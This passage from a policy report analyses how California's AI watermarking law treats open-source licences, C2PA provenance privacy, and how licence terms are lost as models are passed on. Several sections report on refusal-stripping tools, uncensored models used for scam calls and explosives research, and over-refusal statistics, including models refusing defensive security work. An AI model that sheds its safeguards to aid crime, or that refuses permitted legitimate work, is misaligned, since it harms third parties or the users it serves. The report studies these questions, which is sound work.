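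The draft's compulsory terms might have caused this kind of conflict. The GPL forbids distributors from adding restrictions beyond a short list, and it would probably have forbidden a term against disabling the marking. A developer whose model included other people's GPL code could then have obeyed both the statute and the licence only by not releasing the model. Kühn accepts this result and writes that everyone in the distribution chain would have to stop conveying the work.

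The GPL resolves the conflict by ending the open release, which is little help to a coalition whose members want to publish models. Section 12 also wouldn't bind a developer that owned all the rights in its model, because a copyright owner needs no licence to distribute its own work. Such a developer could add the terms, but recipients might claim the right to remove them, since the GPL lets people remove restrictions that are not on its list of permitted ones. Lawyers disagree about whether that right applies when the copyright owner added the restriction.

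Section 12 constrains the app firm even less. If the firm runs the model on its own servers and sends only pictures to its customers' phones, it conveys no copy of the model, so the section doesn't apply. If the model runs on the phones, the firm does convey it. But the firm could satisfy both the Act and the GPL by switching the marking back on, so the two don't conflict in the way section 12 requires. If the firm left the marking off, it would break California's law but not the GPL.

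Kühn's fallback, if a court rejected his analysis, was to add to the list of extra terms that section 7 of the GPL permits. That list now lets a developer require recipients to preserve legal notices or mark modified versions as changed. A duty to keep a watermarking function running doesn't clearly fit any item, so the licence would probably need a new version. People who had received a model under only the present version could continue to rely on that version.

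### Copies the developer never sees

Even a valid termination has to reach the people who hold copies. A commentary written in August, while the June draft was still pending, agreed with much of Kühn's account but argued that the draft was wrong to assume a developer's decision to cut somebody off could pass down a chain of recipients and stop them republishing an openly distributed model. Permissive and copyleft licences are both designed to prevent that.

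Suppose the app firm publishes its unmarked version of the model, and a student known only by a username copies it to another site. Under the GPL, the student's permission to use the developer's work comes directly from the developer, not from the firm. If someone loses their rights under the licence, people who received copies from them keep theirs. Apache 2.0 also grants permission directly to each recipient. So if the developer terminates the firm's licence, the student keeps their permission, and so does everyone who downloads the model from the student.

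The draft was narrower than this criticism implies. It required only the terminated licensee to stop using and sharing the system and that licensee's copies and modified versions of it. It had no rule that terminated the student too. It already covered only identifiable licensees and required no monitoring, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June. The commentary concluded that the licensing rules would require almost nothing of a developer who publishes weights for anonymous download.

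That makes the rule less of a threat to open developers, but it also makes it less useful to the public. Under the enacted procedure, an unmarked system can stay available for a week after the developer finds out. If people download the unmarked version 500 times a day, that allows

7 × 500 = 3,500

more copies, in addition to those already in circulation. The licensee must then repair its version or withdraw it, but nobody has to recall the copies.

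The enacted text fixes some of what the commentary criticised. The licensee's duty to stop no longer depends on termination of the licence, so it applies even when the licence is irrevocable, as an Apache licence is. The text keeps the duty to stop "making available" the system, but that duty still applies only to the licensee who receives the notice.

The procedure also does not cover the student because it applies to a licensee who modified the system so that it no longer complies, and the student only copied a version somebody else had modified. The developer would have no duty to send the student a notice, even if it learned the student's name. From January 2027 the rule for hosting sites may fill part of this gap by barring the site where the student posted the model from knowingly offering it. Someone who downloads the unmarked copy and uses it at home has no duty under either rule.

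### What the compromise gave each side

The legislature amended the bill on 21 August, four days after WITNESS asked it to keep compulsory termination. An Assembly analysis on the CalMatters page describes the new procedure as "notice-and-cure" and as accounting for "common digital licensing practices". The analysis credits unnamed stakeholders, so it doesn't prove that the coalition's letter caused the change, but the amendment addresses the letter's main complaint.

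| | June draft | What the coalition wanted | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer releases the model | Licence must require compliance and allow termination | Tell users about best practice in the documentation | Notify licensees of their legal duties |
| When the developer learns that a licensee has disabled the marking | Terminate within 72 hours | No duty to revoke the licence | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
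| What the licensee must do | Stop after termination | Comply with any duties it has as a developer | After a notice, repair the system or stop, and report back |

The coalition got what it wanted on licences. A developer can now release an image model under Apache 2.0 or the GPL without changing either licence, because telling people about the law does not restrict what the licence lets them do. For a public download, a statement beside the licence file would probably satisfy the duty to notify, since the Act prescribes no form. Neither licence lets a developer terminate it merely because someone disables the marking, so in practice these developers have to give notice, even though the Act appears to offer a choice between notice and termination.

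The coalition's position on documentation was not adopted. The duties to send a notice after a violation and to report a licensee who ignores it go well beyond a paragraph of best practice. The procedure also covers the gossip site, which the coalition's proposal would not have covered.

WITNESS and the Conservancy lost compulsory termination, but licensees who remove the marks still face a consequence. The loss probably matters little to them for open models, because termination under Apache 2.0 could have been challenged from the start. It may matter more for closed models, whose developers can cut a customer off but may now prefer to send a letter. The Conservancy's broader aim was to defend the Act as good policy, and the Act survived.

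The result also resembles the GPL more closely than the draft did. Under version 3, first-time violators permanently regain their rights if they fix the fault within 30 days of receiving the copyright owner's notice. California allows four days, and the fault is a breach of its statute rather than of the licence. A copyright owner can sue someone who violates the GPL, but a developer has no such claim under either licence against a licensee who has only disabled the marking. If that licensee ignores the notice, the developer can do little more than report it, and any penalty depends on whether a public lawyer decides to bring a case.

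Both houses then passed the bill without a vote against it, and the Assembly's analysis lists no opposition on file. In its post, GitHub supported the bill's transparency aims and asked for "targeted amendments", although Kühn had described the companies as opposing the legislation. The legislature's willingness to rewrite the licence provision makes it unlikely that the provision was a deliberate attack on open source, which is what the critic who replied to the Conservancy had called it.

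## The view that recipients should be free to remove safeguards

Some people who retrain open-weight models believe that nobody should have to keep safety tuning they did not choose. Others argue that provenance data threatens privacy because it can identify a confidential source or a film-maker who has never used AI. The two arguments have different supporters. WITNESS, a leading source of the privacy argument, still wants AI marks to survive every hand-off.

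### Whose values the tuning carries

Safety tuning reflects its developer's judgement about what a model should refuse. The page for *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, part of a family of retrained open models, argues that a developer's alignment is the same for every application, and that whoever runs the model should decide the alignment instead. On this view, responsibility then falls on the user, as with a knife, a gun or a car.

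Nous Research, which makes the Hermes models, takes a similar position. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium and Quesnelle (2024) write, "For Hermes, there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime." They describe training data that strongly encourages the model to follow instructions exactly and neutrally, and contrast this with commercial models that may refuse on moral grounds.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a free tool for removing refusals, makes a more political argument. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast in May 2026, he compared AI to a search engine and complained that very few companies decide what is acceptable. He also said that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

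These views fit the open-source tradition. The Open Source Definition requires a licence to allow modification and doesn't let it exclude any field of use, such as business or genetic research. A developer who adopts such a licence has little ground to complain when someone trains the refusals out of a model. But a legislature can still ban modifications or uses that the licence allows.

### Refusals that get in the way of work

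Researchers call it *over-refusal* when a model declines a harmless request. *OR-Bench* (2024), an early large benchmark for it, contains 80,000 test prompts and 600 toxic ones to check that a model isn't agreeing to everything. It tested 32 models from eight families. *OR-Bench* also calls refusal a "false binary", because a model can often give a useful answer that leaves out the harmful part. Someone who finds a model too cautious therefore has options besides keeping every refusal or removing them all.

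Computer security is a good example, because defenders need to discuss attacks and a model with safeguards may refuse to help them, while an attacker with an unrestricted model does not face these refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutral requests, even when the purpose was defensive. They refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. Models were more likely to refuse when users said the work was authorised, perhaps because people trying to trick a model say the same thing.

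*Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) gives a broader but less useful comparison. Nous Research wrote 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models typically refuse, and gave higher scores to models that answered. Hermes 4 scored 57.1 in its reasoning mode, against 17.67 for GPT-4o and 11.34 for GPT-5. The low scores are partly a result of how the company chose the categories, and they don't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

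The scoring shows that Nous Research wants some refusals. A model gained points by refusing in three categories: harm to minors, exploitation and trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. If the prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a model that answered everything would score about 91, and one that refused everything would score about 9.

People have other legitimate reasons to want a model without refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, gave NPR the examples of catching criminals and doing cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said the police might simulate possible attacks. These uses support letting people modify models, but most of them don't require anyone to publish the result. A security team can retrain a model on its own cases and keep it in-house, and researchers can share one through a page that admits only approved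 users. Weidmann's argument about power is different because it depends on everybody being able to get the model.

### What Perplexity changed in DeepSeek's model

In February 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 often avoided subjects that China censors, or answered with the government's position. eWeek describes both models' answers to a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction, while R1 1776 analysed the risks, including possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

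According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and used them to build software that detects censorship in several languages. It then used the software to collect 40,000 user prompts that had triggered censored answers, and trained the model on new answers to such prompts.

Perplexity's description page for *R1 1776* reports two kinds of test. The company gave the model more than 1,000 questions on sensitive subjects and used human reviewers and other language models to judge whether it evaded them. Perplexity also ran standard benchmarks, on which R1 1776 reasoned about as well as R1. The page reports no test of whether R1 1776 still declined the harmful requests that R1 declined. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a reader can't tell from the page whether Perplexity removed only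 the censorship.

Whether this stripped a safeguard depends on who decides what is harmful. China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that damages national unity. A Chinese official could therefore describe R1's answer on Taiwan as the result of safety tuning and R1 1776 as a model with its safeguards removed. Most people outside China would call the same answer a defect, because it withheld information from users and protected a government from criticism.

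The second description is more convincing, but besides removing something, Perplexity had to supply new answers, so it chose what the model would say about Taiwan. The company calls the result unbiased and factual but, according to The Decoder, has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from. In *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*, a post on the model's discussion page, the user Jefeng asked whether Perplexity would publish them. The model's weights are under the permissive MIT licence, but without the training data outsiders can judge the new answers only by questioning the model.

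### Rules that might separate a safeguard from a defect

A duty to keep whatever the developer trained into a model would have obliged Perplexity to pass on Chinese censorship, which is a serious objection to any general duty to preserve safety tuning.

The EU's compute threshold doesn't distinguish Perplexity's training from training a model to help with terrorism either, because both could use equally little compute. If each of Perplexity's 40,000 examples were 2,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have used about 1/185,000 of the compute used to train the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

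The table applies four possible rules to Perplexity's model and to two others.

| Rule for anyone who publishes a retrained model | Perplexity's model | A model retrained to analyse malware | A model with every refusal removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the developer's refusals | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Regulate only retraining above a third of the original compute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
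| Keep refusals on a short legal list of serious harms | Allowed if those refusals survive | Depends on what the list says about security work | Forbidden |
| Publish tests of harmful requests before and after | Allowed with results | Allowed with results | Allowed with results |

Only the legal list separates Perplexity's model from one with no refusals. It could cover a few acts that nearly every country treats as crimes against other people, such as child sexual abuse. Nous Research's three exceptions suggest that even critics of refusals might accept such a list. A government might add its own political concerns, and China would presumably include Taiwan. But a narrow list set by statute is still easier to contest than a developer's private judgement.

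Publishing tests would complement the list by showing whether the listed refusals survived, but on its own it would inform people without preventing anything. A duty to keep refusals would also miss some models, because some developers publish a *base model*, which has had no safety tuning, beside the tuned version. Someone who starts from the base model and never adds refusals has removed nothing, so the duty would not cover them even if their model answers every request.

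### People who never agreed to the change

Those who favour duties reply that the harm often falls on people who neither modified the model nor run it. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one member wanted help using AI for scam calls and another recommended Weidmann's tool. The owner of a Dolphin model may accept responsibility for its alignment, but the people who answer scam calls haven't agreed to the risk.

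Dolphin's makers would presumably say that the law should punish the scammer, as it punishes someone who misuses a knife. That is right, but punishment depends on catching the scammer. A model running on someone's own computer needs no internet connection, and its developer can't see what people ask it.

Weidmann's comparison with a search engine is also incomplete, because an ordinary list of search results doesn't encourage the user. Hunter told NPR that some modified models do, for instance by praising a plan to build a bomb, and that this worried him more than the information.

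But the evidence of harm in these accounts is anecdotal. One person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research the explosives needed to destroy a building, which is alarming but could be a boast. People have also used chatbots with intact guardrails to plan violence, so removing guardrails can't be responsible for all of the danger. How much it adds depends partly on what modified models will do when asked. Sokhansanj tested this in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* with prompts on subjects such as election disinformation.

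The objection that removing safeguards can harm third parties still leaves recipients much of their freedom to modify models. It has little force against retraining a model for private research or publishing one that talks freely about Taiwan. It is much stronger against giving everyone a model that will help with any crime, because the modifier's choice then puts other people at risk.

Weidmann's point about power is also partly right. If unrestricted models are useful for defence and research, it would be unhealthy if only a few large companies had them. Giving approved independent researchers access would reduce that problem, though Weidmann could fairly ask who would approve them.

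### A film-maker who never used AI

The privacy argument concerns provenance data and doesn't depend on anyone wanting a less restricted model. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (July 2026) describes seven scenarios in which Content Credentials expose people. Mike Masnick retold several of them in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026).

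In one example, a documentary film-maker uses editing software that attaches Content Credentials, because her foreign distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the advanced panel where this can be turned off. She then films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise, and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

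The scenario is fictional, though around thirty experts reviewed the WITNESS report, according to WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026). The concern has some separate support from *Privacy Vulnerabilities in C2PA Content Provenance Systems* (2025), a talk at a media technology conference that reported substantial weaknesses in how the format works in newsrooms.

A duty to preserve all provenance data would force the press group to either publish the film-maker's name or withhold the clip. Complete freedom to strip the data would protect her better, provided she can trust the group and nobody intercepts the file on the way. But stripping all of it would also remove evidence that the clip is genuine, and the managers could then call it an AI fake. WITNESS says such false denials have become a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. The film-maker needs a way to remove her name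 and keep the rest of the data.

### Redaction and what it leaves behind

C2PA's redaction feature partly allows that. The press group could redact the entry that holds her name, but the World Privacy Forum explains that the record of the deletion normally shows the entry's type. A viewer may therefore learn that the clip once had a named creator.

The signature is harder to deal with. C2PA signatures rely on X.509 certificates, and Paquin (2026) points out in *Privacy for C2PA signers* that whoever issued a certificate can always recognise it. If the software gave the film-maker her own certificate, the issuer could trace the clip to her even after her name was removed. A court or government could then demand her identity from the issuer.

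Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, which stops a stranger from linking two pictures to the same phone, but the issuer can still trace each picture. Paquin built prototypes of two methods that would hide the signer from the issuer as well. One uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the signer's certificate is valid and came from a trusted authority, without revealing which certificate it is. Existing checking tools can't read the result without changes, so the film-maker couldn't rely on it today.

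Watermarks can also undo a redaction. If her software had put a watermark in the video and stored the original manifest in an online repository, someone could use the watermark to find that manifest and see her name. C2PA (2024) acknowledges this risk in its assessment of possible harms and recommends that creators choose whether to use such repositories and be able to delete their manifests from them.

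### When identity is optional

C2PA mainly replies that nobody has to provide a name. In its assessment, it describes the format as opt-in and requiring no sensitive information. According to its security guidance, the core specification stopped treating people and organisations as actors in its trust model in version 2.0. The specification still supports identity entries but leaves their definition to other specifications.

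The film-maker's name got into her file through one of those other specifications, written by the Creator Assertions Working Group. C2PA has therefore moved the problem out of its core format without solving it for her. Her software also didn't follow C2PA's user guidance, which calls for clear consent before a product collects data. As the World Privacy Forum observes, C2PA's designers can't enforce good practice. Using the software was formally optional, but her distributors insisted on it.

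Governments could apply the same pressure. The WITNESS report, as quoted by Techdirt, warns that a state could, without any change to the specification, require journalists to register their identity before their work can carry verified credentials. The report describes a well-meaning regulator who doesn't understand the format as a more likely danger in the near term.

Apple's new camera feature suggests that a photograph can be verifiable without naming anyone. On the iPhone 18 Pro, the camera sensor signs the raw picture, and the signed file stays on the phone (Gregory, 2026, *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). If the user later wants a public version, Apple's servers check the device's signature and replace it with Apple's own, which is the same on every such picture. The process doesn't need the user's location. Gregory, who works for WITNESS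 and was briefed by Apple before the launch, praises the feature for separating trust from identity.

The public version shows everything the sensor recorded, including anything the photographer later edited out. A photographer who blurs a protester's face would have to avoid sharing that version. A rule requiring her to pass on the most complete provenance available would expose the protester, even though it protected the photographer.

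### Data about systems and data about people

Legislators can also distinguish between kinds of data. California, for example, lets platforms delete anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. A platform that received the film-maker's clip could remove her name and keep the record of the editing software. But the law doesn't require the platform to remove her name, and it does nothing about the copy she has already sent abroad.

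Another of WITNESS's scenarios shows why the distinction can fail. A human rights organisation records war crimes and leaves its name off the footage. In places where its staff are safer, it uses the same recording tool but publishes under its own name. A hostile government that already knows the organisation works in the area searches public credentials and finds the same tool signature on both sets of files. If 10,000 people use the tool worldwide but only three groups use it in that region, the tool's name narrows the search to those three.

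California's definition might allow for this, because in that region someone could reasonably link the tool to its user. But a platform's software couldn't detect that, so it would classify the recording tool's name as data about a system and keep it.

Checking credentials can also expose readers, because some tools contact an outside server that may log the reader's internet address, the time and the file. C2PA (2024) replies that its specifications prefer data stored inside the file, which a tool can read without fetching it from elsewhere. This risk is a reason to regulate checking tools, but letting recipients strip the data would do little for readers.

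### What viewers can still ask for

The objection about third parties also applies to provenance data, since a viewer misled by an unmarked fake never agreed to the removal of its mark. But viewers have little need for the film-maker's name, because they can judge whether the clip is real from a trustworthy signature by the press group. The objection therefore does not rule out a freedom to remove identifying data. That freedom should also cover details, such as the name of a rare tool, that could identify someone when combined with other information.

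The objection to removing safeguards is much stronger when the safeguard is a statement that AI made the content. That statement doesn't usually identify anyone, and removing it takes information away from viewers.

But California's marks must convey the time and a unique identifier as well as the statement, and a company that keeps the records could match the identifier to a customer's account. Someone who uses AI to mock an official in a repressive country would have good reason to remove the identifier. A rule could permit this if the person left a plain notice of AI origin in its place, but an unsigned notice would be easy to forge, and a signed one would need a signer willing to protect the user's identity.

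## Whether licence terms reach the next recipient

Use restrictions usually disappear from public view as people build on a model, and a developer may be unable to enforce them against anyone who never agreed to them. Licences such as OpenRAIL-M require each recipient to pass the restrictions on, but large audits of public models and applications suggest that few do. However, a missing restriction doesn't prove that anyone misused a model, and most popular models have no use restrictions.

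*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Only 21.2% cited an acceptable use policy, a developer's list of forbidden uses. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive licences and 15% stated no licence.

The share of licensed models with restrictions also seems to be falling. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, found restrictions in the licences of 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 Hugging Face models that had a licence. An earlier count by some of the same researchers put the share at 24% in January 2024. If both counts used the same definition, the number of models with restrictions almost doubled, to nearly 80,000, but the number under other licences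 grew faster.

### What four licences require

The Llama, OpenRAIL-M and Gemma terms all forbid certain uses, but they put the restrictions in different places. Apache 2.0 forbids none.

| Licence | Where the forbidden uses are | What a recipient must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Community License | In a use policy that forms part of the licence | The licence terms; a derived model's name must also begin with "Llama" |
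| OpenRAIL-M | In the licence itself | The restrictions, in any agreement that covers the model |
| Gemma terms, as of 2025 | In a separate Google policy | A copy of the agreement |
| Apache 2.0 | Nowhere | The licence text and the copyright and attribution notices |

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes the Gemma clause, which covers every third party who receives Gemma or a model derived from it. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that licences with use restrictions commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if the application's own code has a different licence.

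Apache 2.0 gives a developer almost no way to add a use policy. As Chae and colleagues explain, section 2 of the licence grants broad permission, and section 4 lists all the conditions for passing copies on. Alibaba nonetheless publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, most of which are under Apache 2.0. The policy isn't mentioned in the licences or on the models' description pages, so a recipient could read everything that came with a Qwen model without learning about it. Of the 500 models, 19.2% were Qwen models.

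A developer can also drop its restrictions from one release to the next. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, according to McDuff and colleagues. Perplexity therefore had no use restrictions to pass on when it retrained R1 to remove the model's censorship.

McDuff and colleagues listed 25 common clauses in 2025 and 22 in their earlier study. Neither list includes a ban on training a model to stop refusing requests. An individual developer's policy may contain such a ban in its own words, and policies change between versions, but the ban would have to reach the next recipient in the same way as every other term.

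### Whether copyright protects a model's weights

Copyright would solve much of this problem because nobody may copy a protected work without permission, whether or not they have read the licence. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that US copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights.

Copyright may not protect model weights, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office has compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist, because the machine determines how to carry them out. Henderson and Lemley extend the comparison to training, where developers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Second, copyright doesn't cover a procedure or method of operation, and weights arguably qualify as one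 because they determine how a computer turns an input into an output.

A developer could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates a program somebody wrote by hand, whereas weights have no such original.

The other copyright arguments are also weak. A developer might call the weights a compilation of its training data, but it usually doesn't own the data, and gathering whatever is on the web takes little creativity. Copyright probably protects the software that runs the model, but this helps the developer very little because users can run the same weights with other software.

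No court had settled whether copyright protects model weights when Chae and colleagues reviewed the question in 2026, and they thought it unlikely. Without that protection, licence terms that restrict use would lose their usual legal basis, and so would the GPL's requirement to share modified versions on the same terms.

### Whom the developer can sue

Suppose the developer in the orchid example released its image model under OpenRAIL-M and made everyone click to accept the licence before downloading. The fine-tuner accepted, then published her orchid version with the licence field empty. The app firm downloaded it from her page without agreeing to anything and now sells a service that makes pictures for harassing people, which the licence forbids.

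| Whom the developer sues | If copyright protects the weights | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuner | Breach of contract, perhaps infringement | Breach of contract |
| The app firm, which agreed to nothing | Probably infringement | Probably no claim under the licence |
| The app firm, if it had agreed to the terms with the fine-tuner | Perhaps infringement | Breach of contract, if the court lets the developer enforce somebody else's agreement |

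Without copyright, the developer can enforce the licence only against the fine-tuner. She harassed nobody, but she breached the licence by passing on a model for drawing orchids without including the terms. The developer would have trouble showing that this cost it any money, and she may have little money to pay damages.

The third row lists "perhaps infringement" because US courts distinguish between two kinds of licence term. Some terms limit the permission to copy, so breaking them can infringe copyright. Others are only promises, which a licensor must enforce under contract law. Henderson and Lemley cite a case in which the Ninth Circuit required a connection between the broken term and one of the rights that copyright grants. A ban on harassment has no obvious connection to copying, so even a developer with a valid copyright might have to rely on contract law.

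The dispute also depends on who may enforce the agreement between the fine-tuner and the firm. The lawyer Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, notes that the licence requires recipients to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement about the model, but doesn't specify who can enforce them. He reads this as a duty to make the restrictions enforceable, not to enforce them. On that reading, the fine-tuner could include every restriction, hear about the harassment and do nothing without breaching the licence.

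Mitchell also asks whether the person who was harassed could sue. Under US contract law, an outsider can sometimes enforce an agreement as an *intended third-party beneficiary*, someone the agreement was meant to benefit. When he wrote in 2023, the Software Freedom Conservancy was using a similar argument to enforce the GPL against the television maker Vizio. The Conservancy had bought televisions containing GPL software but had written none of it. Licence drafters could avoid the uncertainty by naming who may sue.

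### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

The developer's claim against the fine-tuner might also fail. In the United States, state law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides, or *preempts*, state claims that amount to copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley point out that preemption can apply even when copyright doesn't protect the material, because otherwise a company could use a contract to recreate a right that Congress chose not to grant.

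Genius, a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of displaying copied transcriptions in breach of the site's terms of service. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it couldn't sue for copyright infringement, and the Second Circuit ruled that copyright law preempted its contract claim. Courts in several other parts of the United States follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, under which a contract claim almost always survives preemption because it requires an agreement and a copyright claim doesn't. A model developer's chances of enforcing its licence terms could therefore depend on where it sues.

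Enforceability also depends on the term. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be most hostile to bans on building competing models, but think some narrow restrictions on harmful use might survive. Copyright gives nobody a right to prevent harassment, for example, so a ban on harassment doesn't duplicate it. A flow-down clause is more open to challenge because it sets conditions for distributing copies, and copyright already includes the right to control distribution. A court might therefore uphold a restriction on use but refuse to enforce the clause that requires it to be passed on to the next recipient.

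### What developers had enforced by the end of 2024

As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce responsible-use terms, although suitable cases existed. People had used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which the models' licences would almost always prohibit, but the developers didn't sue them.

In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to sites that hosted unofficial copies of its first Llama model. Meta was therefore assuming that it had a copyright in the model. It eventually gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

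In August 2024, San Francisco's City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual pictures. The case relied on California's law against unfair business practices, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a licence. Henderson and Lemley favour this approach in general. They want legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because companies also use their licence terms to hinder competitors and discourage research. SB 1000 later moved California towards this approach for provenance data.

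Even without lawsuits, the terms may deter companies with something to lose, as supporters of these licences argue. But the threat is less credible to a company whose lawyers know Henderson and Lemley's argument that the enforceability of such terms is questionable.

### How terms disappear between models

Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and compared licences in 320,065 pairs of a model and one derived from it. The licences differed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes were from company licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to permissive and copyleft ones. Derived models that dropped the Gemma terms, which required every recipient to get a copy, most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT instead.

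This rate measures something different from the much higher loss of about 41% of visible restrictions per step implied by Xu and colleagues' audit. Laufer and colleagues counted changes among licences of every kind, including permissive ones that a fine-tuner has little reason to change. Xu and colleagues began with models with use restrictions and counted a restriction as lost if the next publisher stated no licence.

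Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Their data could also be explained by developers letting software write a model's description page and never thinking about the licence. A derived model's page is about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derived models' pages contain wording that indicates automatic generation.

Evidence from merged models, which combine the weights of two or more models, also points to omission. Xu and colleagues looked at merges in which at least one parent had use restrictions. When all the parents with a known licence status were restricted, 4.5% of the merged models had a permissive licence. When some were restricted and others weren't, the figure was 6.6%. Mixing restricted and unrestricted parents therefore seems to make permissive relicensing somewhat more likely, but it was rare in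 both groups. Across the whole audit, missing information was the main reason an outsider couldn't tell which restrictions applied.

Licence terms persist better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues scored the licences of Python packages that depend, directly or through other packages, on software under the GPL. On a scale where the GPL scores 1 and a fully permissive licence scores 0, the average fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth. Python packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, so a tool can trace the original licence even if nobody restates it. The comparison is loose, since a package that depends on another isn't a modified copy of it, but it suggests that openness alone doesn't cause licence terms to be lost.

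### From models to applications

In a 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues traced Hugging Face models into the GitHub projects that used them. They collected licence data on 1.6 million models, chose the 9,112 with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub for Python code that named one of them. To exclude code that only mentioned a model in a comment, they checked each file for about 11,000 patterns that indicate use. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 projects. A scanner then identified the licences in each project's files.

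Of 362,424 links between a model and a project with known licences, 128,568 (35.5%) conflicted with the model's licence. In 84.9% of the conflicts, a model with a use-restricting licence was used in a project with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with use-restricting licences led to a project with the same kind of licence. For models with copyleft licences, the figure was 25.3%.

The 35.5% figure depends heavily on the researchers' rules for deciding which licences conflict. Using the table behind the European Commission's licensing tool gives conflicts in only 3.2% of cases, and using one from an earlier study gives 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these tables miss conflicts because they were designed for ordinary software and didn't account for use restrictions. That is a good reason to prefer the newer rules, but the 35.5% figure still partly reflects an interpretation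 of what the licences require.

Some of the conflicts may also have involved no failure to pass on licence terms. The audit looked for code that names a model. Such code often doesn't include the weights but downloads them from the developer's Hugging Face page, where the original licence is still in place. A programmer who puts an MIT licence on that code has licensed only the code. If the model's terms apply when someone distributes the model, the programmer may not have had to pass them on. The audit is better evidence that people who install applications don't see the model's terms than that 35.5% of these uses broke a licence.

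In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to whole chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. They traced 232,270 chains and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. In 24.9% of the chains with a licensed model, the application had no declared licence.

Among the 87,639 chains with a known licence at every stage, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive licences stayed in place from start to finish in 95.1% of cases, while every type that imposed stronger obligations did so in fewer than 7%. Use-restricting licences carried over from model to application in 4.2% of cases, about ten times the rate in the 2025 audit, which had a different sample.

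StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence that restricts its use. In the sample, 321 applications built on StarCoder declared a licence, and 314 of them declared a different type from StarCoder's. Someone who read only the licence of one of those 314 wouldn't learn about StarCoder's restrictions.

Jewitt and colleagues could trace only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models whose pages declare their training data, and they concentrated on popular ones. Developers who document their data may be more careful about licences than others. If so, the loss of licence terms could be worse elsewhere, but the audit can't show whether it is.

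### Permissive licences lose their terms too

An audit of permissive licences makes it less likely that these losses happen because people dislike use restrictions and discard them on purpose. MIT, Apache 2.0 and the similar BSD licence require people who pass on a copy to include little more than the licence text and copyright notices, which takes a minute and doesn't limit anyone's use of the model.

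Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked whether people include the licence text and copyright notices when they share work under a permissive licence. From 124,278 chains of datasets, models and applications, they selected the 28,724 in which all three had a permissive licence label. They then searched the files for the text and notices instead of relying on the labels.

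Of 4,077 models checked, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications on GitHub, 74.2% had both. Among applications built on models that had both, only 5.75% kept the model's notice.

The contrast between GitHub and Hugging Face suggests that whether publishers pass on licence terms depends more on habit than on hostility to the terms. GitHub users have a long-standing custom of putting a licence file in every project. On Hugging Face, a publisher can choose "MIT" from a list of labels and stop there, so the model's files may never include the licence text that should accompany them.

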